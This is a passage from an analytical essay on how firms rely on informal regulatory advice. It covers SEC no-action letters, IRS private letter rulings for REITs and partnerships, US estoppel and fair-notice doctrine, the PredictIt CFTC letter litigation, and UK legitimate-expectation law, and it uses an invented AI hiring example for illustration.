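But everyone could still look up decades of old answers, which staff had given as a reason for stopping. The season therefore can't show that companies would have managed without the letters. It shows only that an informal norm can outlast its source for at least a year where lawyers on both sides know it well and someone can sue over a departure from it. The norm lasted partly because the rule itself remained in force throughout. A regulator that had published only eight case studies, as the DRCF has,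 would leave firms with much less guidance to consult.

One season is also too short to show how fast such a norm weakens. Companies were cautious in 2026 partly because they did not know how investors and courts would react, and they now have a better idea. If exclusions that contradict the old letters become more common over several seasons, that would be much stronger evidence that the norm depended on the staff's support.

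### The 2027 season

There may be no clean second test of what happens when the regulator stops answering. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) ended all staff replies indefinitely on 14 August 2026. Companies can no longer get even the short "no objection" reply, though they must still send notice of an exclusion. A&O Shearman advises them to be as moderate as they were in 2026.

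A month later the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that the rule exceeds its powers and that state law and companies' own governing documents should decide which proposals get a vote. Comments closed on 20 November. McRitchie (*Lobby Day*, 2026), who opposes the change, says a final vote could come before the 2027 season. He complains that the SEC estimated the savings at about $39.6 million a year but put no dollar value on any of the rule's benefits. Experts told Webb and Gambetta (*SEC shareholder proposal changes*, 2026) that a lawsuit could put the abolition on hold.

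In March, As You Sow and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, filed another lawsuit against the SEC, this one over the original halt. They argue that the November announcement was in effect a legislative rule issued without public comment. If they win, staff may have to start answering again, at least while the underlying rule exists.

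If the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8, the old letters will interpret a rule that no longer exists, but lawyers might still use them. Jones Day expects that some states may adopt a similar system, and lawyers arguing about "ordinary business" under a state's version would have few other sources to consult.

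## Can a statute stop private tax rulings from becoming precedents?

Securities lawyers were free to cite letters the SEC had sent to other firms, and they did. Congress tried to prevent this in tax. Section 6110 of the US tax code requires the IRS to publish its private letter rulings with the names removed, and paragraph (k)(3) bars anyone from using or citing them as precedent. The ban has had some effect, because a company that wants the same certainty as its competitor must usually get its own ruling. But companies still read the published rulings and asked for ones that went a little further. In two fields, this continued until the IRS paused its rulings and wrote a regulation for everyone.

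### How the rulings became public

In February 1972 a public-interest group called Tax Analysts and Advocates used the Freedom of Information Act to ask for the IRS's rulings on a tax break for mining companies. The IRS refused. According to Tax Notes' *Tax Analysts And Advocates v. IRS* (2000), a federal court ordered it to release some of the documents the following year. Tax Notes' *FOIA Requires Disclosure of Letter Rulings* reproduces the 1974 appeal judgment, which held that the Act covered letter rulings. The group then sued for all the rulings the IRS had never published, in a case before Robinson (1975), in *Tax Analysts & Advocates v. I. R. S.*

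Companies wanted the rulings too. In *Fruehauf Corporation v. Internal Revenue Service*, a later judgment in a parallel case, Engel describes how the company won access to rulings on the excise tax on cars and trucks. An appeals court upheld the order granting access in 1975, but the Supreme Court set that decision aside in 1977. Congress had by then passed section 6110, in 1976, after the Senate Finance Committee held a hearing on the subject in November 1975 (*Public Inspection of IRS Private Letter Rulings*, 1975).

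The ban on precedent has a practical justification. If taxpayers could cite every letter against the IRS, senior officials would have to review each one almost as carefully as a regulation, and requesters would wait longer. The statute allows the Treasury to relax the ban by regulation, but the regulation that LegalFix reproduces only repeats it. The ban does not change whatever status rulings already had for excise taxes, the kind of tax for which IBM once claimed the same treatment as a competitor.

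### Who decides what to cut

The statute, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 6110 Public inspection of written determinations*, requires the IRS to delete names, addresses and other identifying details before publication. The IRS must also delete trade secrets, confidential business information and a few other categories, such as geological data about wells.

The IRS's *Written Determinations Under Section 6110*, a chapter of the manual for its lawyers, explains how they keep rulings from identifying taxpayers. They replace names with letters of the alphabet, and avoid exact sums of money and detailed descriptions of property unless the recipient needs them to understand the ruling. They then remove anything else that would let a person "generally knowledgeable" about the relevant community identify the taxpayer. For a steel company, that community is all steel producers, but it may also include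 people near the plant if the ruling concerns land. They do not have to guard against readers with inside knowledge.

If the taxpayer wants more deletions, an IRS lawyer telephones to discuss them without revealing what the ruling will conclude. The taxpayer then has 14 days to send further arguments. If the two sides still disagree, the IRS issues the ruling with the deletions it has chosen, and the taxpayer can ask the Tax Court to order more deletions before the ruling is made public. Anyone else can sue to have deleted text restored, and whoever opposes disclosure has the burden of proof.

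The public normally sees a ruling about three months after the IRS notifies the taxpayer. If the deal it concerns is unfinished, the taxpayer can delay its release by up to nine months. Readers can also request the taxpayer's original submission, with similar deletions.

The statute also guards against favouritism. If an outsider such as a member of Congress or a trade association contacts the IRS about a pending ruling, the published version must give the date of the contact and the type of outsider. Anyone then has three years to ask a court to name the taxpayer, and the court must do so if the evidence reasonably suggests impropriety or undue influence.

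IRS (2015), a 33-page ruling for a company that stores boxes of paper records, shows how much detail can remain after these deletions. The company wanted the IRS to treat its steel storage racks as real estate. The published version explains that engineers or architects design the racks for particular buildings, crews anchor them to the floor, and the company sells them for scrap when it leaves. But a letter replaces the number for their strength, so readers learn only that each level can bear "approximately A times" the load of a floor in a typical commercial building. Another storage company with lighter racks can't tell whether they are strong enough.

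The company's name was easier to work out. The law firm Alston & Bird (2015) thought the ruling had probably gone to Iron Mountain, which had already told investors that the IRS had agreed to treat its steel racks as real estate (Iron Mountain, 2014). The published ruling is dated two weeks after that announcement, so it may not be the letter Iron Mountain described, but the description fits. The deletions therefore did little to conceal who had requested the ruling, and they removed a figure that followers needed.

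### Rulings that everyone may use

The IRS can also answer a question for everyone by issuing a revenue ruling, a published statement of how the law applies to a described set of facts. Any taxpayer whose facts match can use it. Section 6110 does not cover revenue rulings, so the ban on precedent does not apply to them.

In a 1971 revenue ruling, for example, the IRS concluded that mobile homes in a planned community were real property. The owner had removed the wheels and axles, strapped each home to the ground with at least six steel straps and connected it to water, sewers, gas, electricity and telephone lines. In a 1975 revenue ruling on a microwave transmission station, the IRS counted the towers, the building and the fence as real property, but not the antennae or the electronic equipment.

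A follower can compare its own property with the property in these rulings, and IRS lawyers use them as precedents themselves. In the steel-rack ruling, they concluded that the racks were comparable to the items that had qualified in 1971 and 1975. But the items that failed in 1975 included self-supporting equipment racks bolted to the floor and ceiling. The lawyers described those racks but did not explain why the storage company's racks should be treated differently. Their reasoning about permanence suggests an explanation, since the steel racks were custom-built for each building and the 1975 racks came ready-wired from a factory. Alston & Bird said that relying on the old revenue rulings made the decision "seem easier than it was".

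Revenue rulings work this way only if the IRS keeps issuing them. *New Proposed Regulations Provide Welcome Guidance on the Definition of Real Property*, a briefing by the law firm Proskauer, reports that between 1975 and 2014 the IRS published no guidance on whether particular assets counted as real property for investment trusts. Companies with newer kinds of property had to ask for private rulings.

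### Power lines, pipelines and steel racks

A real estate investment trust is a company that mostly owns property and pays no tax on the profits it distributes to shareholders, who pay the tax themselves. At least 75% of its assets must be real estate, cash or government securities, and most of its income must come from rent and similar sources. A company with a lot of valuable equipment can therefore become a trust only if enough of the equipment counts as real estate.

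A 1962 regulation defined real property to include buildings and "other inherently permanent structures". It excluded machinery and other assets "accessory to the operation of a business". Keator (2013), in *REITs and the Expanding Universe of "Rents from Real Property"*, describes five private rulings that applied this definition to infrastructure:

- In 2007 the IRS approved a network that carried something from a "generation source" to its users. The published text called it "a", but Keator understood it to be electricity.
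- In 2009 it approved a local gas network, including the compressor stations.
- In 2010 it approved a facility for storing and distributing an unnamed product, with its tanks, pumps, boilers and blending devices.
- In 2011 it approved wireless and broadcasting towers, along with permanently installed backup generators.
- In 2012 it approved a deepwater oil platform, but not the machinery on it.

The IRS made almost identical findings in the first two rulings. In both, it found that the parts depended on one another, that moving them wasn't feasible, and that the system was a passive conduit for something made elsewhere. The ban stopped the IRS from citing the 2007 ruling as a precedent in 2009, but it didn't stop the IRS from using the same reasoning.

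Keator, a tax lawyer, then drew general principles from the series, which Congress had forbidden judges and officials to do. He listed five features that the rulings generally shared, such as a lease that makes the tenant responsible for running the facility. He advised other lawyers to make sure their clients' projects had these features before giving an opinion or asking for a ruling. The trusts' trade association, Nareit, also tracked rulings in its *Private Letter Rulings for Government Relations Committee Meeting Discussion*, which sorts them by type of property and links to the steel-rack ruling and others on fibre-optic cable and billboards.

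Demand grew, and Crouch and O'Pray (2013), in *Revival of REIT Rulings Could Mean Good News for Companies*, saw a "considerable expansion" in the types of company with unconventional property that were becoming real estate investment trusts (REITs). Iron Mountain announced its plan to become one in June 2012. Skadden (2013) reports that a year later the company disclosed that the IRS was "tentatively adverse" to treating the company's racks as real estate. According to Iron Mountain's *Form 8-K* (2013), the IRS had set up a working group to study its definition of real estate, and the company did not expect a firm answer until the group finished.

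The IRS paused its work on ruling requests for about five months. *REIT Conversions* (Martin, 2013) quotes an email in which the IRS said it had put requests on hold to ensure "a uniform and consistent approach". The IRS told Iron Mountain on 14 November 2013 that it would resume this work, and the company got its favourable rulings in June 2014.

By then the Treasury Department and the IRS had proposed a regulation, published on 14 May 2014. Alston & Bird thought that Iron Mountain's request and others like it had probably helped prompt it. FindKnowDo's *IRS Officials Discuss New Proposed Regulations Defining REIT Real Property* reports that IRS officials gave another reason at a conference that June. They said the public guidance was out of date because trusts now wanted to invest in mobile-phone towers and data centres, which did not exist when the IRS issued its last revenue ruling on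 the subject.

Under the final regulation in the IRS's *Definition of Real Estate Investment Trust Real Property*, published on 31 August 2016, a permanent structure other than a building qualifies as real property only if its function is passive, such as sheltering something or providing a route for it, rather than active, such as manufacturing. A pipe qualifies, but a machine that pushes gas through it has an active function. The compressor stations approved in 2009 may therefore not qualify, unless they count as parts that help the pipeline serve its passive function.

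The rule makers also refused to turn one fact from the rack ruling into a general test. In 2014, IRS lawyers had treated the need for a building permit and a certificate of occupancy for every rack as a sign of permanence. Someone then suggested that any structure with a certificate of occupancy should normally count as real property. The Treasury and the IRS declined because local rules differ, and some places might issue a certificate for a tent.

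Existing rulings that conflicted with the regulation lost their effect for tax years starting after it was published. A trust that used the calendar year therefore had four months to adjust. But the Treasury and the IRS said the rule mostly clarified existing law, and they let companies apply it to earlier years too. A follower that had bought mobile-phone towers without a ruling could use the regulation to defend its past tax returns if the towers met the new definition.

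### How partnerships kept asking for more

The other series concerned partnerships whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Since 1987, US law has generally taxed them as corporations because Congress feared that companies were becoming partnerships to avoid corporate tax. Congress exempted partnerships if at least 90% of their income qualifies. Qualifying income includes passive income, such as interest and rent, and income from finding, extracting, processing, refining, transporting or marketing natural resources.

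The law did not define any of those activities. According to the IRS's *Qualifying Income From Activities of Publicly Traded Partnerships* (2017), partnerships had no earlier guidance to rely on about which specific activities qualified. This caused little trouble for the first 20 years, when the IRS issued at most a few private rulings on natural resources each year and often none. In 2013 it received more than 30 requests.

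The IRS gave three reasons for the increase. One was the ban on precedent, because a partnership that could not rely on a competitor's ruling had to ask for its own, even if it did much the same thing. Lawyers were also unwilling to give a formal opinion unless Congress clearly had the activity in mind. Finally, investors wanted higher returns, which encouraged partnerships to seek approval for less traditional kinds of income.

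The ban thus in one sense worked as Congress intended, because partnerships did not simply rely on a competitor's letter, as firms often did in securities law. But it also led to a steady stream of similar questions to the IRS from partnerships that had read the earlier answers. Typically, a partnership asked the IRS to approve everything in a competitor's ruling, plus something "marginally different".

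This put the IRS in a difficult position because it wanted to treat similar taxpayers alike. Refusing the small addition could look unfair, but accepting it gave the next requester a new starting point. Suppose a regulator approves hiring software because a recruiter reads every rejected application. Another firm asks if its recruiter can read nine in ten, and a third asks about eight in ten. Each step seems small, but after enough of them recruiters read hardly any of the rejected applications.

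The IRS admitted that its one-by-one answers risked treating similar partnerships differently or allowing more income than Congress had intended. In March 2014 it announced a pause in giving them, which it lifted on 6 March 2015. Two months later, the IRS and the Treasury proposed a regulation, and the final version took effect on 19 January 2017.

The proposed regulation's treatment of water shows how fine the distinctions had become. Companies that drill for gas inject large amounts of water into the ground, and some partnerships earned money by delivering it. Congress had excluded water from the list of natural resources, so income from delivery alone did not qualify. But producers must dispose of the used water as the law requires, so a partnership that did this for them was more closely tied to gas production. The regulation therefore let a partnership count its delivery income if it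 also collected the water afterwards and either cleaned or disposed of it.

Partnerships objected that a driller often hired one company to bring the water and another to take it away. The final version lets a partnership count the income if it supplies water only to natural-resource businesses and also runs a disposal service in the same area. One commenter thought even the proposed version was too broad and wanted to limit the tax exception to businesses that possessed the resource.

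The final regulation gave partnerships up to ten years to adjust. A partnership with a favourable ruling can keep using it until the end of the tax year that includes 19 January 2027, which for most businesses would be 31 December 2027. Several partnerships had asked to keep their rulings permanently, arguing that revocation would harm investors and teach taxpayers not to trust rulings. The IRS replied that it had always been able to revoke a ruling that was wrong or no longer matched its views, and that Congress had also allowed ten years when it created the exception in 1987.

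### Whether the rulings were norms or loopholes

| | Investment trusts | Publicly traded partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| What the rulings widened | The property a trust could hold | The income a partnership could earn without corporate tax |
| Earlier guidance for everyone | A 1962 regulation and revenue rulings from 1969 to 1975 | None on specific activities |
| Pause in rulings | June to November 2013 | March 2014 to March 2015 |
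| Proposed regulation | May 2014 | May 2015 |
| Final regulation | August 2016 | January 2017 |
| Time to adjust | Until the next tax year | Up to ten years |

The trust rulings seem mostly to reflect a norm that later became a rule. Skadden (2013), on the defenders' side of that year's debate, argued that the recent conversions did not result from any change in the definition of real estate. The IRS's own review supports this, since officials said the "vast majority" of the rulings were consistent with existing law and with one another. Hunton & Williams' *IRS Issues Proposed Regulations That Would Clarify Definition of "Real Property"* (2014) found that the proposal generally followed the private rulings' approach. Mondaq's *Final Regulations Clarify The Definition Of Real Property Under The REIT Rules* notes that the final text expressly covers types of property the IRS had approved privately.

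However, the IRS was reviewing its own work, and "vast majority" implies some exceptions. Critics can also cite the racks of Iron Mountain, a storage company that had generally depreciated them for tax purposes as personal property, not as part of the building, until it wanted to become a trust. The company did switch to a slower write-off when it changed its position, which added to its taxable income over four years. The IRS allowed the racks to count as real property for trust purposes but gave no opinion on whether they were real property for depreciation.

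The partnership rulings were closer to a loophole, but an unusual one because the partnerships, unlike the rival in the invented hiring case, described their plans openly and got permission. The problem was that a request could seem reasonable compared with the last ruling and still be far from what Congress had meant to exempt.

The partnerships also have a reasonable defence. The IRS itself linked some of the new requests to changing technology and to companies specialising in tasks that larger businesses had once done themselves. If an oil producer can treat water disposal as part of production, it is not obvious why a specialist doing the same job at the same well should lose the tax advantage. The final regulation reflected much of this argument. EY (2017) lists activities that were added or clarified after the proposal, including some blending and the liquefaction of natural gas. It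 is unclear how many earlier rulings fell outside the new limits, so the activities outside them may have been few compared with those the regulation confirmed.

The two series probably differ in large part because of what the IRS had published before they began. When someone asked about a mobile-phone tower, IRS lawyers could compare it with the towers in the 1975 revenue ruling, which had been public for decades. For a partnership that delivered water, they had only a short list of activities in the statute and the letters they had already sent. Regular revenue rulings on natural resources might have stopped the drift much earlier, but the IRS would have had to write them before the industry had shown which questions mattered.

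The transition rules also treat followers better than the ban on precedent suggests. A partnership without a ruling can use the same ten years if its shares were trading and it was earning the income before the proposal came out in May 2015, and if its reading of the law was reasonable at the time. It need not show that it relied on anyone's ruling. A partnership that went public or took up the activity after that, but before 19 January 2017, also gets the extra time if the income qualified under the proposed regulation. But a company that had planned to go public because of a competitor's ruling, and was still private on that date, gets no extra time unless it has its own ruling.

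## When can a firm hold a regulator to its advice?

When the IRS withdrew its rulings to partnerships, it chose to give the partnerships up to ten years to adjust. A firm whose regulator is less generous may have to go to court. US courts almost never force a federal agency to follow its informal advice, though they sometimes cancel a penalty or make the agency explain why it changed its position. UK and EU courts start from a principle more favorable to firms and can protect people who relied on a clear official assurance. This protection helps AI firms less than it might, because regulators that publish AI case studies take care not to give such assurances.

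### Why estoppel fails against the US government

Between private parties, estoppel requires that one party made a misleading statement and that the other reasonably relied on it, changed position as a result and ended up worse off. People have often tried to use estoppel against federal agencies, but according to the Department of Justice's *209. Estoppel*, an archived entry in a manual for government lawyers, no Supreme Court decision has allowed it.

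The leading modern case is *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). A farmer insured his wheat with a government insurer, whose agent told him that the whole crop qualified. Part of the crop was reseeded wheat, which a published regulation excluded. After the crop failed, the insurer refused to pay for that part. The Supreme Court sided with the insurer, holding that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official is exceeding his authority. It also treated the regulation as binding on the farmer whether or not he knew what was in it.

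In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a non-profit home-care provider had used a federal job-training grant to hire staff. It asked whether it could also claim their salaries from Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and a manager at the insurance company that handled its Medicare payments said yes. The insurer repeated this advice several times, always orally. It should have referred the question to the government but didn't for about two years. The advice was wrong, and the government demanded $71,480 back. By then the provider had expanded, having made about 4,000 home visits in 1974 and more than 81,000 over the next three years.

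The provider lost for two reasons. The Court did not consider it worse off for having to return money it should never have received. The provider had also relied on a spoken opinion about policy from someone it should have known did not make policy.

Both reasons would matter to a firm with informal advice about AI. Suppose the employer in the invented hiring example saves money on recruiters because an official has wrongly told it that a quick check is enough. If it later has to hire them, it loses only a saving it was never entitled to. It would have a better argument if it had spent heavily on software it could not otherwise use. Relying on a written answer from the right department would also be easier to defend than relying on a phone call, unless the answer came with a warning not to rely on it.

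The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) are more sympathetic. Charles Richmond, a former navy welder with poor eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. He asked a navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing the pension. The specialist described a rule that Congress had replaced four years earlier and gave him an official form, written in 1981 before the change, that stated the old rule. Richmond took on overtime, earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

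The Court refused to restore the payments because the Constitution allows the government to spend money only as Congress has authorised, and Congress had not authorised them. A firm resisting a fine does not ask for public money, so this reason would not defeat its claim. The claim would still face the broader objection in *Heckler* that everyone loses if an official's mistake stops the government from enforcing the law. The Court has left open the possibility of estoppel succeeding in some extreme case. But by 1990 it had reversed every lower-court finding of estoppel it had reviewed, so a firm would be unwise to rely on estoppel.

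The judges in *Richmond* also feared that agencies would give less free advice if they had to pay for their mistakes. This is plausible, but the IRS still issues private rulings even though it lets the taxpayers who receive them rely on them. An unexpected bill for a clerk's mistake is harder to manage, but agencies can probably keep giving binding advice if they decide in advance who may rely on what.

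### What a firm can argue instead

Congress can give firms a defence by statute, and the Court noted in *Richmond* that Congress had sometimes done so. One example is the protection for employers who follow a Labor Department opinion letter in good faith. The AI Act's exemption from fines for sandbox participants is a similar defence in the EU. These defences spare a firm most of the difficulties of estoppel. They also settle whether a firm is protected when it follows advice given to another firm, which it is under the Labor Department's letters but not under the AI Act.

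Without such a statute, a firm can argue that it did not have fair notice. The fair notice principle bars an agency from punishing someone for breaking a rule whose meaning they could not reasonably have known. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the agency's reading of its rules on disposing of toxic chemicals but cancelled the company's fine, because the rules had not made that reading clear enough.

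Fair notice is unusually useful to followers because it depends on what the agency made clear to the public, regardless of who asked. A rival could point to a published summary and argue that a reasonable reader would have thought its own hiring process was lawful. But this argument usually protects a firm only from punishment for past conduct, and the agency can still order it to change. Publication can also count against a firm. If the agency explained in the summary that the recruiter must read the applications, the rival can hardly claim it had no warning about batch approvals.

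A firm can also challenge the way an agency changed its position. The agency must show that it knows it is changing its position, give good reasons and consider any "serious reliance interests" its old policy created. It can meet these requirements and still abandon its advice, so a firm that wins may get only a better explanation or more time.

The Supreme Court narrowed this route in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its approval system for new tobacco products to e-cigarettes, but it let existing products stay on sale while their makers applied. It published guidance about the evidence it wanted. Two makers of flavoured liquids then submitted applications that included marketing plans. The FDA rejected the applications because they lacked sufficient scientific studies, and it did not consider the plans. An appeals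 court accused the agency of changing its requirements without warning.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the appeals court. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), the justices found that the FDA's earlier statements were "largely noncommittal" or did not directly contradict its later actions. The National Law Review says the appeals court mistakenly treated guidance full of caveats as a definite position. Hedging its advice therefore also helps protect an agency against the charge that it changed its position.

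According to Carlton Fields, another law firm, the Court accepted that agencies should not mislead the firms they regulate. But the Court also held, Gibson Dunn notes, that a firm's expectation about when an agency will choose to enforce the law is not a serious reliance interest. Most firms that follow advice given to another firm have only such an expectation. A company that copies a competitor's plan after reading the competitor's no-action letter is guessing that the agency will not act against it either.

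The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) criticises the decision. It argues that making policy case by case undermines the rule of law, because firms must work out the rules from whatever they can learn about individual decisions. The criticism applies even more to anonymised summaries, because they leave out some of the facts a reader would need. But if courts treated every cautious hint as a commitment, agencies would have good reason to stop giving hints.

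The White House has tried to get agencies to answer more questions. In October 2019 President Trump signed an order on "pre-enforcement rulings", which covered no-action letters, advisory opinions and letter rulings. A White House fact sheet described the order as telling agencies to offer opinion letters to anyone who asked. *White House Orders Agencies To Offer Opinion Letters Or Does It?* points out that the order only required agencies to propose procedures for giving rulings within 270 days, as far as was practicable and lawful.

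President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. President Trump cancelled the revocation four years later, but this does not clearly restore the order, so a firm should not count on it.

### How PredictIt got its letter and lost it

The dispute over PredictIt, a market where people trade on election results, went further than any of these arguments. In 1993 CFTC staff had sent the University of Iowa a letter allowing it to run a small election market without registering it. Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, later wanted to open a similar market to American traders. Only Iowa could rely on its letter, so Victoria requested its own in August 2014.

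The university modeled its market on Iowa's but asked for more traders, higher stakes, more people from outside universities and some advertising. It proposed a limit of $850 because it calculated that, with inflation, $500 in 1992 was worth $844.99 in 2014. The staff's reply, CFTC (2014), accepted all four changes because they would make the market's predictions more accurate and so more useful for research. The tax partnerships likewise asked for everything in a competitor's ruling plus a little more.

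The letter required the market to serve academic purposes, with unpaid university staff in charge and fees that covered only basic costs. It allowed contracts on a short list of election outcomes and on interest-rate decisions by the US central bank. The division's staff warned that any change in the material facts could make the letter void, and the division kept the power to withdraw it "in its discretion".

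In August 2022 they used that power. Their notice, CFTC (2022), listed nine conditions and said the university had not complied, but did not identify any condition it had broken. They wanted all remaining contracts closed by 15 February 2023.

The university already knew more than traders and academics, who had only the unexplained notice. In a replacement letter, CFTC (2023), staff wrote that they had given the university's representatives three reasons at a meeting in June 2022: a for-profit company called Aristotle was running the market, a university subsidiary was receiving money from Aristotle, and the market had listed contracts that the 2014 letter did not cover.

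The staff had some grounds for complaint. The market had taken trades on the number of Ebola cases in the United States, whether Pope Francis would leave office and how often Donald Trump would tweet in a given week. Its website listed fees of 10% on profits and 5% on withdrawals, which looked high for a service that was supposed to cover only its costs. But the unusual contracts had begun in 2014, and the staff said they had spent considerable time on the market ever since. An outside observer could reasonably have concluded that the staff did not mind. Staff themselves complained that the contracts gave the false impression that staff had approved them.

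A firm that copied the market as it actually operated would therefore have copied the violations too. The same could happen with hiring software if the firm that asked for advice told the regulator that a recruiter read every application, then later let the recruiter skim them. A rival could see the skimming and assume that the regulator had approved it.

### Why the appeals court protected the market

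Traders, academics and companies that helped to run the market sued in September 2022, but Victoria University did not. In *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them by two votes to one.

The court treated the letter as a kind of licence, because the university had asked for permission to run an unregistered market and CFTC staff had granted it. It also held that the withdrawal of the letter was final, since nobody at the CFTC could hear an appeal. The court found that the withdrawal had legal consequences because, under the CFTC's rule, the recipient of such a letter "may rely" on it. This followed the court's 2022 decision about a Labor Department advisory opinion, on which the requester could also rely.

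The judges then concluded that the withdrawal was probably arbitrary, because staff had given no reasons and had not explained why existing contracts could not run until they expired. The judges refused to accept the reasons in the replacement letter, which arrived after the hearing and while a court order protecting the market was in force. They thought the letter had problems anyway, such as not giving the university the chance to put things right that the law on licences requires.

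The CFTC's main objection was that a no-action letter is an enforcement decision. Judges normally leave prosecutors to decide whom to charge, and *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* argues that they should treat these letters the same way. The paper describes a letter as one official's opinion that enforcement may be unnecessary, and argues that withdrawing the letter gives the firm no new duties. The dissenting judge also thought that the letters determine nobody's rights or obligations.

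The comparison with a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone works well when staff refuse a letter, because the firm is then no worse off than before it asked. It is also convincing when an outsider wants a court to cancel someone else's letter, and the majority accepted that such cases might be different. It is less convincing for PredictIt. The CFTC told the court that PredictIt was "free to continue unabated" without the letter, but staff had given it a date for closing its contracts. Prosecutors who reconsider a decision not to charge someone do not usually set such a deadline.

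Even so, *Clarke* is a weak basis for a general right to rely on advice. The court decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to win, and Judge Ho, whose vote was needed for the majority, wrote separately that the court did not have to decide the question of finality yet.

The court also reasoned that long-standing policies create serious reliance interests, citing, among other cases, its own early ruling in the e-cigarette dispute. Two years later, the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's approach to that dispute. The cases can still be reconciled, because the university had a specific letter and a rule that let it rely on that letter, while the e-cigarette companies had guidance full of caveats. But a court that wanted to limit *Clarke* could cite the later decision.

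### Did the ruling make regulators more cautious?

The CFTC warned that agencies would write fewer letters if people could challenge them in court. The majority replied that giving reasons also makes an agency's decisions more legitimate. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SEC, CFTC Come Under Fire for Letters Blessing Company Actions* (2023) expected staff to add more reasoning and internal review, which would make firms wait longer. Staff might also hesitate to write letters that covered a whole market. Within two months of the ruling, two manufacturers' associations had sued the SEC, arguing that three of its no-action letters could also be challenged.

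More reasoning would help followers, who could see which facts had mattered. Longer waits would mostly hurt requesters. Brookings suggests that the CFTC could also protect itself by having the commissioners make the decision themselves. The court had dismissed the staff's later explanation, but it would presumably treat a new decision by the full Commission differently.

CFTC staff, at least, have continued to issue letters that cover a whole market. *CFTC Staff Issues Uniform No-Action Position on Swap Reporting for Event Contracts* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026) describes one from May 2026. Two divisions adopted a single no-action position on reporting and record-keeping for certain event contracts, the type PredictIt offers, if traders put up the full amount at stake. This suggests that the strongest version of the CFTC's warning was wrong, though it does not show how many other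 letters staff decided against writing. A uniform position can be much more useful to followers than a letter to one firm, because staff write it for a type of product from the start.

### How the case ended

The two sides reached a deal in July 2025. CFTC staff amended the 2014 letter to let the market move to a new American non-profit with a board of academics. The table compares the terms of Iowa's market with those in the two letters about PredictIt.

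| Term | Iowa's market | 2014 letter | 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | 2,000 per election | 5,000 per contract | No limit |
| Most a trader can invest in one contract | $500 | $850 | The federal limit on campaign donations, then $3,500 |
| Political contracts | Elections | A short list of election outcomes | Elections and other significant political questions, except war, terrorism and assassination |
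| Who is in charge | Unpaid university staff | Unpaid university staff | A non-profit, which can pay its directors and hire for-profit companies |

The amendment allowed much of what staff had complained about, including Aristotle's day-to-day role. It also continued the gradual expansion that began when Victoria University asked for slightly more than Iowa had. Inflation cannot explain an increase from $850 to $3,500 in 11 years, but staff said they also wanted a more active market that would produce better data.

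As the second part of the deal, a federal court in Texas entered final judgment in PredictIt's favour on 22 July, according to PredictIt (2025). The judgment declared the CFTC's earlier attempts to close the market invalid and barred the agency from trying again on the basis of the market's current structure and features. This is PredictIt's own account, and the judgment was part of an agreed settlement, so it is poor evidence of what a court would have decided after a full trial. Still, PredictIt now has a court order against the CFTC, which is much harder to withdraw than a staff letter.

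### What a follower can claim in the United States

The plaintiffs who won in *Clarke* had not requested the letter, and the CFTC argued that only its beneficiary could sue. The court replied that the law on agency procedure lets anyone sue if an agency's action harms them. But these plaintiffs used or served the market that had the letter. A competitor that had copied that market would have been operating without permission even before the CFTC withdrew the letter, and winning the case would have restored a letter on which it still could not rely.

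The amended letter has the same limit. The new organisation becomes the beneficiary but cannot pass the letter on to anyone who buys the market from it. A competitor that wants the new terms will have to ask for them.

The better precedent for a competitor is *IBM v. United States* (1965). Remington Rand, a rival computer maker, had received a private ruling that it did not owe excise tax on its machines. IBM asked for the same treatment, and the IRS eventually refused. The US Court of Claims held that the IRS had abused its discretion by taxing one company but not the other on similar products, and IBM got a refund.

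IBM argued that the IRS had treated it unequally, not that the IRS had promised it anything, so it did not have to prove that it had relied on a letter addressed to someone else. But IBM had asked for its own ruling. The case gives much less support to a firm that only reads about a competitor's answer, because that firm has not given the agency a chance to treat it equally. Congress later made it harder for firms to rely on other taxpayers' private rulings by barring their use as precedent.

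The decision suggests that a follower relying heavily on a published answer should take the simple precaution of writing to the regulator, citing the answer and asking for the same treatment. If the regulator agrees, the follower becomes a requester. If it refuses, the firm learns this before building the product. The risk is that the regulator then knows what the firm is planning.

### Legitimate expectations in the UK

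UK courts can stop a public authority from going back on an assurance if doing so would be unfair enough to amount to an abuse of power. Lawyers call this protecting a legitimate expectation. The leading test for informal advice comes from a tax case, *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents* (1990). Insurance agents at Lloyd's of London who had bought index-linked bonds argued that tax officials had led them to believe the tax authority would treat the indexed part of their gains as capital, not income.

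Lord Justice Bingham ruled against the agents. He said the taxpayer must disclose the specific transaction in full, make clear that it wants a considered ruling and explain how it plans to use the answer. The official's statement must then be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification".

This arrangement is sensible because the authority knows what it is committing itself to, and a firm that hides an awkward fact cannot hold it to the advice. In the invented hiring example, the requester would have a reasonable start on a claim because it explained how its recruiters worked. It would not if it had described what they were supposed to do, knowing that they did something else.

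The DRCF's advice to Business E, a software company serving financial advisers, would almost certainly fail the second half of the test. The document opens with a qualification that covers everything in it, so a court would struggle to find an unqualified assurance there.

Firms other than the one that got the advice face a further difficulty, because they disclosed nothing to the regulator. But UK law sometimes lets people rely on guidance without a private conversation. In *Davies and Gaines-Cooper* (2011), taxpayers relied on a general booklet about who counted as a UK resident. The UK Supreme Court accepted that people could in principle hold the tax authority to guidance it had published for everyone, but decided that the booklet, read as a whole, did not promise what the taxpayers claimed.

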